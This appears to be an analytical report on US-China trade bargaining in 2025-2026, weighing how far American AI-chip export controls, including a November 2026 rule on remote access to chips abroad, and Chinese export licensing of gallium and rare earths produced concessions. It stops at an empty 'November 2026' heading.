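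The United States and China seem to fit the description of rivals, and many of their concessions look like those of governments that expect further conflict. China's two-month suspension of its minerals ban, for example, is easy to reverse. Washington's decision in January 2026 to consider licences for certain advanced chips is harder to explain this way, because delivered chips stay in China. Under Drezner's argument, a rival should resist making this sort of concession.

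Part of the difficulty is that his model has one sender and one target, whereas Washington and Beijing each play both roles. If they trade concessions of similar value, neither enters the next dispute weaker, so fear of future conflict need not prevent the exchange. The argument should hold fairly well for one-sided concessions and less well for balanced swaps. If either government made a large, permanent concession and got nothing in return, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

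### Recent work on chips and Chinese coercion

Recent studies of the chip controls tend to examine whether the controls hurt China's chip industry rather than whether they won concessions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with the Cold War controls that Western governments coordinated against the Soviet bloc through the CoCom committee. It cites observers who report equipment shortages and limited yields of usable chips at Chinese manufacturers. *China's semiconductor conundrum* (2025) also assesses how American controls are reshaping the industry. Damage to the industry can be a source of leverage, but it doesn't show that Beijing conceded anything.

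In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) considers technology controls alongside embargoes, financial sanctions and tariffs. She assessed 20 cases of American pressure against 11 criteria, but she chose the cases for variety, so her results don't yield a success rate. She argues that the overall economic balance between sender and target matters more than any single chokepoint, and that targets will always adapt.

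China's record of winning concessions through economic pressure looks poor. CSIS's *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (2023) found that Chinese economic coercion had rarely achieved its immediate aims, though it had probably deterred other countries to a degree that is hard to measure. The Diplomat's *Time to Rethink Narratives on China's Economic Coercion* (2023) says the CSIS study covered eight cases since 2010 and quotes a similar conclusion from Australia's Lowy Institute. *China's Use of Economic Punishment*, from Singapore's RSIS, adds that Beijing failed to stop Lithuania from letting Taiwan open a representative office.

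This record does not transfer directly to the talks with Washington. In none of the eight cases did China impose significant costs on the target's economy as a whole, so they are weak evidence of what severe pressure can do. China has also built an extensive set of coercive tools within a decade, based on its 2015 National Security Law, as Kumar (2026) describes in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*. SUERF's *Geoeconomic Pressure* estimates that China now gets most of its coercive power from manufacturing inputs, while a much larger share of America's comes from finance. The minerals dispute of 2025 involved inputs that American factories could not easily replace, which makes it a stronger test of economic pressure than a boycott of a small country's exports.

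### Four tests of cause

A success rate cannot tell us why a particular concession happened. For that, four questions are useful:

1. Did the concession follow the pressure closely?
2. Did officials describe an exchange?
3. Did the other side reciprocate?
4. Would another cause have produced the same act?

Pape treats timing as critical evidence. If a government refuses for months and then gives way days after a new restriction, the restriction is a good candidate for the cause. In many of the environmental disputes that Drezner examined, targets changed their behaviour within days of the US imposing sanctions, once they saw that the threat wasn't a bluff. Timing can also rule out pressure as the cause if it came after the government's decision, unless somebody had warned the government privately.

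In the US-China talks, summits and expiry dates bring many decisions into the same few weeks. When two pressures arrive days apart, we can learn very little about cause from their order. The date on a published rule can also mislead, because officials may have settled its contents much earlier.

When timing can't show the cause, Pape relies on credible statements that the target's decision-makers made at the time. Such statements are the best evidence when they are awkward for the speaker. A government's boast that it forced a rival to yield is weak evidence, and an admission from the rival is much better. Denials are also weak evidence because, as Drezner points out, both governments often have reason to hide a successful threat. The target doesn't want to be seen yielding, and the sender may want to protect its victory or spare an ally embarrassment.

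A readout, a government's published account of a meeting, has the same weakness because officials write it for audiences at home and with the next round of talks in mind. Someone who read only one government's readout of the 6 November 2026 video call would have missed the other's complaint.

An item in only one government's readout may be a demand rather than an agreement, and either side may have raised topics that the readouts omit. When both readouts include the same commitment, we can be fairly confident that it exists, but they may not show what either government gave for it.

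Evidence of reciprocity helps distinguish an exchange from a one-sided concession. It is strongest when the two governments' concessions match in date and duration, so that each can withdraw its own if the other does. But two governments can also relax restrictions in parallel because both want a calm summit. A government can also impose a restriction mainly so that it can later offer to lift it, so it makes sense to compare the result with the position before the dispute began. By that measure, MOFCOM's suspension of its gallium ban only restored what American civilian buyers had lost in December 2024.

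Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure, but comparisons can help identify other causes. If Washington relaxes the same rule for countries that applied no pressure, or if officials had planned the change before a dispute began, Chinese pressure probably wasn't necessary. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule is weak evidence that Chinese pressure worked, because BIS had already declined to enforce the rule.

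Most chip decisions will have several plausible causes, including company lobbying and mineral shortages. Pape's standard, which credits sanctions only if no other explanation is more credible, fits these cases poorly because pressure might hasten or enlarge a concession that Washington was already inclined to make, without being the main reason for it.

Trump's delay of tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit shows how much the tests can establish. The timing fits, and his remark about not insulting China just before arriving connects the delay to the visit. China also extended its suspension of the minerals ban instead of letting the suspension lapse in late November, and may have done so in return. But Trump mentioned no exchange, and Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, so the limits might have come late anyway. The summit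 probably affected the date, but the evidence doesn't establish that Beijing secured the delay by extending the suspension.

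## How much leverage does the United States get from controlling computing power?

The chip limits that Trump put off before the Shenzhen summit would have added to the controls that BIS has been building since October 2022. The bargaining power that the controls give Washington depends on how much compute Chinese companies lose when BIS tightens a rule and how much they would gain if it relaxed one. Both amounts are hard to measure, partly because Chinese companies have repeatedly found other ways to get compute after BIS restricted one.

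### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The US rule of 7 October 2022 required licences to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also covered chipmaking equipment and items for Chinese supercomputers (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule applied to a chip only if it combined high calculating power with a fast connection to other chips, since developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with two chips that it sold legally in China, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but much the same calculating power as the restricted chips.

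BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. The revised rule relies on total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips also need one if their performance is high for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits.

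Until the October 2023 rule, a Chinese company could buy restricted chips through a subsidiary abroad. Before the latest changes, exporters needed a licence to ship them to about 40 countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

China could escape these limits by making its own chips, so BIS has also restricted what it needs to make them. BIS tightened the equipment controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. This memory is stacked beside the processor and supplies it with data. Without enough of it, a fast processor is idle much of the time. Chinese chip designers had been buying it from abroad. The December rule also extended American jurisdiction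 to more foreign-made products, which matters because much of the memory and machinery comes from South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

Foreign foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, offered another way around US export controls. A Chinese designer could order through an intermediary and hide what the chips were for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required foundries and chip packagers to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise.

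Chinese companies could still rent computing power. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, the analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies.

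The Biden administration responded that same month with the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, then sorted countries into tiers and exempted trusted buyers and small orders. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training), because a company that obtains the weights doesn't need the chips that produced them. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the rule got its power from restricting everyone first, which let BIS make data-centre companies accept strict tracking and reporting in return for an exemption.

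BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and American partners and allies. For the next year and a half, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they couldn't legally buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, observed in May 2026 that BIS could have limited this by attaching conditions to chip exports but had historically not done so, probably because officials saw no imminent threat. BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, when it issued the remote-access rule.

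### How the remote-access rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters of advanced chips, or of servers containing them, now need a licence if they know the hardware is going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips they can use, so a large data centre can stay below the threshold if it rents only a small part of its capacity to these companies.

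Dividing 12 million by the H200's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips are enough to cross the line. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
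| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold is low, at less than half of the roughly 1,700 advanced chips that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive every year without a licence. An operator cannot stay below it by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance workloads over a network, even if the links are only digital.

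Chinese companies can't easily avoid the rule by using intermediaries either. It applies even if the data centre's direct customer is a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Chip sellers have to find out how the data centre screens its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive then needs a licence.

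BIS reviews applications case by case, and for data centres the rule doesn't list the factors BIS will consider. It could approve most applications during a calm month and few during a dispute without changing the rule. Commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, are exempt if the exporter files a report. The exemption covers an important use of AI chips at Chinese shopping and social media companies, as long as the system doesn't generate new content.

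Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, citing BIS guidance. That is 38 days after the trade truce expires, so BIS may still be deciding on many of these licences while the two governments negotiate an extension. Operators that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions", which are a serious penalty mainly for companies that plan to buy more chips.

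Another part of the rule targets diversion, in which a buyer in one country passes chips to a forbidden user in another. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their purpose, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped and to whom. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover remote access. An American cloud company can therefore bring H200s into Malaysia without a licence, but its supplier needs one if the supplier knows the company will rent more than 757 of them to Chinese customers.

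The rule also narrows the foundry route again. If a chip's designer is in China or certain other countries, foundries and packagers lose two of the ways they could show that the chip was unrestricted.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power in Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. Farrell and Newman describe this kind of surveillance advantage. If the rule pushes some of that business to American data centres, the restriction would be weaker, but Washington would learn more about how Chinese developers work.

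### China's four sources of compute

Chinese companies can import chips legally, rent them abroad, buy smuggled ones or use chips designed in China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counted all four sources in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's study, says the institute expects China's total to grow from 4.6 million in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Rental would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, nearly a third of the total by the end of 2027. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the total.

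From these numbers we can work out a rough breakdown, on the assumption that all the rented and smuggled chips are American designs.

| Source, end of 2027 | Share of China's compute | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designs | 35% | 3.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 32% | 2.8 million |
| Legal imports | 26% | 2.3 million |
| Smuggling | 7% | 0.6 million |

The forecast does not account for Washington's restrictions on renting computing power. If BIS refused every licence and Chinese companies found no replacement, they would have about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. That is nearly a third less, but still more than they had in 2026. Legal imports may also fall short of the forecast if Chinese companies keep ordering as few H200s as Bessent says.

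Other estimates of how much computing power China rents vary. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. At the time, ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of that supply to rental. By November, ChinaTalk had built a new model, and its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered the share to about a fifth. Such a large revision in seven months suggests that nobody outside the industry knows the figure well.

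The smuggling estimates are even weaker. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It had found shipments relabelled as tea or toys, and 132 online listings for restricted chips. Epoch AI, a research group, produced a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, more than the forecast implies for two years later. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips made up most of China's AI compute.

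The Institute for Progress assumed in an earlier analysis that China would smuggle 4% of planned American chip production in 2026, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The 4% is a model input, so it isn't evidence of whether smuggling is rising. Expansión also cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within a few months. This is better evidence that the chips have become scarcer in China, though growing demand could also have raised prices.

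Averages probably understate how much rental matters to developers of frontier models, because rented chips tend to be newer and in larger clusters than Chinese ones. ChinaTalk put the rented share of compute suitable for training the most advanced models at a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, or nearly 1,600 times the new licence threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which they accessed remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

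There are early reports of harm. Lin writes that the developer Zhipu is behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model, and that one source expected the new rule to push the release into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot, a rival, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. These predictions are anonymous, and because GLM-5.5 was due in November, it must have been running late for other reasons before a rule of 19 November could affect it.

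A better-documented complaint comes from the founder of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Alperovitch quotes him as saying that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never money. This is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers, but it doesn't show how much pressure they put on the Chinese government, which would have to make any concessions.

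Less compute doesn't translate directly into worse models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that leading Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. It attributes the small lag partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation can make up for missing chips, chip controls worsen Beijing's outcome without a deal by less than the hardware figures suggest. The institute favours tighter controls, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well China copes with less compute.

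### Can Washington enforce the rule?

American officials have had little information about who rents which chips. CNAS (2026) noted in June that cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them. The November rule is meant to solve this by making chip sellers collect the information. Sellers that want to keep exporting and data centres that want more chips both have a strong reason to cooperate. But both also profit from Chinese customers, so BIS has to be able to tell when an answer is false.

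BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, so the paperwork looks manageable. Finding the companies that should have applied and didn't is harder. Renting chips moves no cargo across a border, and shell companies can hide who is using the machines. But the biggest operations are the hardest to conceal, because a training cluster of many thousands of chips needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will use the rule fully. The rule came from outside the department. BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

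US leverage also has a legal weakness. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS has a stronger legal basis for setting conditions on exporting a chip than for telling a foreign company what it may do with one delivered years ago. A court that accepted this distinction could uphold the controls on future shipments but lift them from much of the hardware already abroad.

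BIS also claims that some of this rental was already illegal, because the October 2023 rule required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing capacity remotely. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments contestable. They may still help BIS, because an operator worried about penalties for rentals in 2024 has a reason to cooperate in 2027.

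### Other governments and lost sales

Most of the affected data centres are in countries that gain investment and jobs from them, and BIS needs those countries' help to inspect them. The rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. It also rewards cooperation. For the five countries with new licence requirements, BIS will consider how good their own export controls are and how well they work with American enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, has a presumption of approval for most chip shipments.

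Malaysia has moved in the direction Washington wants. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures will help BIS only if Malaysian officials share them. It is too early to tell whether data-centre companies will drop Chinese customers or apply for licences, which would be the test of Farrell and Newman's theory.

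The United States needs other governments even more for the equipment controls. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments have adopted their own controls. If either relaxed them, the United States could try to maintain pressure on China by invoking its jurisdiction over products that use American technology, but this would start a dispute with an ally.

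The controls also cost American companies sales. The Institute for Progress forecasts that, without them, Chinese demand would have put another 1.8 million H100 equivalents in foreign data centres by the end of 2027, mostly chips sold by Nvidia. Nvidia loses little if demand exceeds supply, because it can sell the same chips elsewhere, but the loss grows if supply catches up. The rule then gives Washington less leverage, and BIS comes under more pressure to approve licences.

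### Threats to tighten, promises to loosen

BIS justifies the remote-access rule on the grounds that China could use rented compute to develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. If officials treat the rule as a strategic embargo, it may hold back Chinese AI without giving Beijing a reason to concede anything. Case-by-case review could provide that reason, because it allows Washington to loosen the rule in practice without repealing it.

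Washington can also threaten to go further, for example by extending its controls to data centres in the United States, but this invites a counter-threat. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, said that China's response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies. So far China has responded to the November rule with a warning of countermeasures and no visible concession. MOFCOM extended its minerals suspension a week later, but this preserved an existing arrangement, and Beijing probably had its own reasons to keep relations calm.

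Promising to loosen controls on computing power gives the United States leverage only to the extent that Chinese companies want what it is offering. They have ordered few H200s but have rented large amounts of newer hardware, so a licence to rent Blackwell chips abroad would probably win larger concessions from Beijing than another licence to import H200s. It would also be easier to withdraw, because a data centre can end a rental contract, while chips delivered to China stay there. A Chinese company would still keep any model it had already trained.

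That same reversibility makes the offer less valuable to a Chinese developer, which has to plan its training runs months ahead and could lose access in the next dispute. Beijing might therefore ask for long licences, and Washington would have to decide how much future leverage to give up for concessions now. Washington's first decisions on existing data centres, due around 17 February, should show how willing it is to grant access at all. However, BIS generally keeps individual licence decisions confidential, so they may become public only if the companies involved disclose them.

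## How did China's control of minerals change the talks?

MOFCOM has the same kind of discretion over mineral licences that BIS has over chip licences. In December 2024, it imposed its first ban on mineral exports that applied only to the United States. Eleven months later, Washington suspended one of its export controls as part of a deal to resume Chinese mineral exports, and the two governments have exchanged suspensions of controls since then.

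### How the licences work

Chinese law treats these minerals as dual-use items, goods with both civilian and military uses. A new licensing regulation and a single list of controlled items took effect on 1 December 2024, as Morrison Foerster's *China's New Export Control Framework* explains. Exporters need MOFCOM's permission to ship anything on the list, and MOFCOM can check who will use the goods and for what.

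MOFCOM says it approves export applications for legitimate civilian use, according to Global Times' *China’s Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%*. It can also refuse applications for exports to one country by default, as it did for the United States in December 2024.

A buyer whose licence is late can't easily tell whether officials are delaying it on purpose or have too many applications, so slow licensing is hard to challenge as a breach of an agreement. MOFCOM also learns from the applications which foreign factories need which metals.

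### Why refining matters more than ore

Rare earths are fairly common but hard to separate. An ore contains many of them mixed together, and they are so chemically alike that a refinery has to repeat the separation hundreds of times. Other factories then turn a few of the separated metals into magnets. A country with a good mine can still depend on China for both separation and magnet-making. Gallium supply depends even more on processing, because producers recover most of it in small amounts while refining aluminium ore.

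Global Times reported that China imported 63,323 tonnes of rare earths and exported 34,706 tonnes in the first seven months of 2026. Much of what it imports is presumably raw or half-processed material for its refineries.

| Material and stage | China's share of world output | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, primary low-purity | 99% | 2025 |
| Natural graphite | about 80% | 2025 |
| Antimony, mined | 36% | 2025 |
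| Rare earths, mined | about 60% | 2024 |
| Rare earths, refined | 91% | 2024 |
| Rare-earth magnets | 94% | 2024 |

The 2025 figures are US Geological Survey estimates, which The Straits Times reported. The Geological Survey also ranks China as the largest producer of germanium metal but does not give China's share. The rare-earth figures match International Energy Agency estimates. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives the same shares for refining and magnets.

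China earned only $584 million from worldwide exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds in the first ten months of 2026, according to ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency warned in July that China's wider controls, if fully applied, could put about $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That number seems to cover all output that relies on the materials, so it is much larger than any likely loss. Even so, buyers could lose far more than they pay for the materials.

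Restricting these exports hasn't cost China much revenue either. The volume of its rare-earth exports fell by 8.7% in those ten months, but their value rose by 46.4%, so the average price per tonne went up by about 60%. The controls don't account for all of these changes, and Chinese refiners may lose customers permanently. In the short run, though, the controls are close to the ideal measure in Nash's model, which hurts the other side and does almost no harm to the country imposing it.

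### From the gallium ban to the London talks

China began with ordinary licensing rules that applied to exports to every country. It announced controls on gallium and germanium in July 2023, graphite in October 2023 and antimony in August 2024, according to a list kept by Global Trade Alert.

Washington moved first in the next round, tightening its controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024. MOFCOM responded the next day with the notice translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). It would "in principle" no longer permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and it would check graphite exports more strictly. The notice cites national security and non-proliferation and doesn't mention the American rule. But the timing strongly suggests retaliation, and MOFCOM had probably prepared the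 ban in advance.

The ban hurt, but it didn't get the December chip controls withdrawn. In its notice, China threatened anyone, in any country, who passed the Chinese materials on to American buyers. But Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reported that some American companies still got supplies by redirecting shipments through third countries. By Farrell and Newman's standard, China did not fully control the chokepoint.

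In April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Within days China required licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths and restricted dealings with 27 American companies. The licence requirement applied to exports to all countries, so car and electronics factories in Europe and Japan also had to wait for approval. Meanwhile, US tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods rose to 125%.

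American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and cut tariffs on each other's goods by 115 percentage points for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The joint statement did not name rare earths. American officials thought the promise included them, but China's commerce ministry still required export licences, and rare-earth magnets remained scarce. By the end of May, Trump was accusing China of violating the deal, and the United States had restricted exports of chip-design software and other goods.

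The two sides settled this in London in June. China would approve rare-earth applications that met its conditions, and the United States would lift its latest restrictions. MOFCOM itself described the American step as corresponding to its own, and Washington removed the limits on chip-design software in early July. This is good evidence of an exchange, with one export control traded for another. (Washington reopened sales of the H20 chip that month too, for reasons that are more disputed.)

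The terms favored China. The United States gave up restrictions that were a few weeks old, returning to its position in April. China kept its licensing system for rare earths and promised only to grant licenses more generously.

### The Affiliates Rule and the October controls

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on a US restricted list could usually keep buying American goods if it wasn't listed itself. The rule extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least 50% owned by listed owners. It added those owners' stakes together, so a subsidiary owned 30% by one and 20% by another was covered, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Control by other means, such as board seats, did not trigger the rule.

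Beijing saw this as a major escalation during a truce. On 9 October China issued six notices on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. They added five more rare earths to the licensing system, along with the equipment for processing them. In one notice, China copied the American approach to foreign-made goods by requiring a Chinese licence for some products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. China's commerce ministry would review applications case by case if the materials were for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses.

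Washington again moved first, but that doesn't prove that the Affiliates Rule caused the October controls. Officials can hardly have drafted six technical notices in ten days. The rule may have prompted Beijing to publish controls it had already prepared, or to make them harsher. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff.

In Kuala Lumpur on the last weekend of October, negotiators agreed on the outline of a truce, which Trump and Xi approved in Busan on 30 October. Euro2day, drawing on the Financial Times, reported most of the terms. China's commerce ministry separately suspended the gallium ban ten days after the Busan meeting.

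| What Washington did | What Beijing did | Agreed term |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended the Affiliates Rule | Suspended the October controls | One year |
| Suspended new port fees on Chinese shipping | Suspended its measures against ships linked to the US | One year |
| Cut a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl from 20% to 10% | Promised to curb exports of fentanyl ingredients | None stated |
| No matching measure announced | Suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | To 27 November 2026 |

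The evidence for an exchange is strongest in the top row. MOFCOM's own account of the talks included both suspensions, each for a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), says the United States agreed to suspend the rule "in exchange for" the Chinese suspension. BIS also had no other obvious reason to shelve a rule that had been in force for only six weeks. However, both governments had other reasons to want a truce, since their earlier tariff deal was due to expire on 10 November.

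China gave up less than the table suggests. Most of the October controls were due to begin on 8 November, and MOFCOM suspended them on 7 November. Beijing thus got Washington to suspend an American rule already in force, largely by agreeing not to begin controls of its own. Schelling's argument about threats that take effect by default fits this case well, because Beijing had set a date and Washington had to act before it or face the shortage.

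This is probably the best-documented case in which mineral pressure won a concession on American export controls. But the concession was narrow. Washington suspended an extension of its controls and kept the chip rules it had built up since 2022. Trump said after the meeting that the two leaders had discussed semiconductors, but not the most advanced ones.

### What China delivered

The two governments left Busan with different accounts of the deal. The White House said in a fact sheet of 1 November 2025 that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would let American users buy them without separate approval for each shipment. The Chinese notices contain no such promise. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspends the six October notices until 10 November 2026. The ministry's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspends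 the ban on gallium and the other materials. Neither changes the April 2025 licensing rules for rare earths.

The April licences cause much of the present shortage. They cover seven metals, including yttrium, which is used in chipmaking and in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and gas turbines. Dân Việt's *Trung Quốc xuất khẩu sang Mỹ số lượng lớn loại đất hiếm* reports that China sent 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026, which raised by half the total sent since the licences began. This implies that China had sent only about 120 tonnes in the previous 11 months. Even with the March shipment, exports over 12 months were down 75%, and some aerospace and chip companies had stopped production.

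Kern, citing the price-reporting firm Argus, writes that by November yttrium cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. Buyers outside China want far more yttrium than China's commerce ministry is letting exporters ship, so weak demand can't explain the gap.

Magnets are a milder case. China shipped an average of 479 tonnes a month to the United States in the first half of 2026, 18% less than the 2022–24 average of 586 tonnes, according to Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). These figures leave out magnets inside finished products. Some American officials said that China was not keeping to the agreement as Washington understood it. Trump and other senior officials were reluctant to press the point, and Greer said only that China's compliance was "not perfect".

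China has done better on soybeans, after a slow start. The White House said after Busan that China would buy at least 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025. In mid-November, US government data showed purchases of only 332,000 tonnes since the summit, and Beijing had not confirmed any figure, according to AP's *USDA data casts doubt on China’s soybean purchase promises touted by Trump* (2025). The deadline later moved to February, and China reached the total in January. Two state companies made all the purchases while private Chinese processors kept buying cheaper beans from Brazil and Argentina, according to traders cited in Reuters' *China hits 12 million ton US soybean target pledged in trade truce* (2026). So Beijing can meet a purchase target when it chooses to, even at an unattractive price.

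China is also on track to buy the 25 million tonnes promised for 2026. Purchases of other farm goods are well behind. In May the White House said that China would buy $17 billion of them a year, with a smaller target for the rest of 2026. HeadTopics' *China US Agriculture Trade Deal Under Scrutiny* (2026), a copy of a Reuters analysis, found that China had bought $7.2 billion worth between January and September, the least for those months since 2019. Whether this breaks the agreement is unclear, because Washington hasn't said when the count began. China also has commercial reasons for buying less, since it has plenty of its own corn and pork, and American beef is expensive.

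Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, gave bdnews24 (2026) another explanation, saying the Chinese have learned that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". If China delivered everything early, it would have nothing left to withhold when Washington imposed its next restriction. This explanation fits China's handling of yttrium better than its handling of corn.

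### Two more months

On 23 September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January instead of ending on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he wanted to see whether the two sides could do "a bigger deal" and complained about the missing farm purchases.

The two-month extension was shorter than either government had first wanted, according to Greer, who said Washington had considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted longer. A short extension makes sense for a government that expects to be in a stronger position soon, or wants to keep the other side under pressure. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, didn't think the delay would help Washington. He said in Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* that the Americans could not end their dependence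 on Chinese rare earths in two months and would be back to ask for magnets. Wu has an obvious interest in sounding confident, but he seems to be right about yttrium, since a large new source outside China isn't due until 2028.

For weeks neither government put the extension into its regulations, and in late October American exporters still did not know whether the Affiliates Rule would return. On 9 November, a day before the rule would have come back, BIS published an extension of its suspension to 10 January (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). China extended its pause on the October controls the same day (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). MOFCOM also prolonged its suspension of restrictions on the 27 American companies and said this carried out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks (UDN, *陸對27家美企限制措施再暫停2個月*,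 2026).

The matching dates and lengths are strong evidence of reciprocity and suggest that neither government trusted the other enough to act first. China's suspension of the gallium ban had a separate expiry date, 27 November, which MOFCOM left unchanged for the time being.

### November 2026

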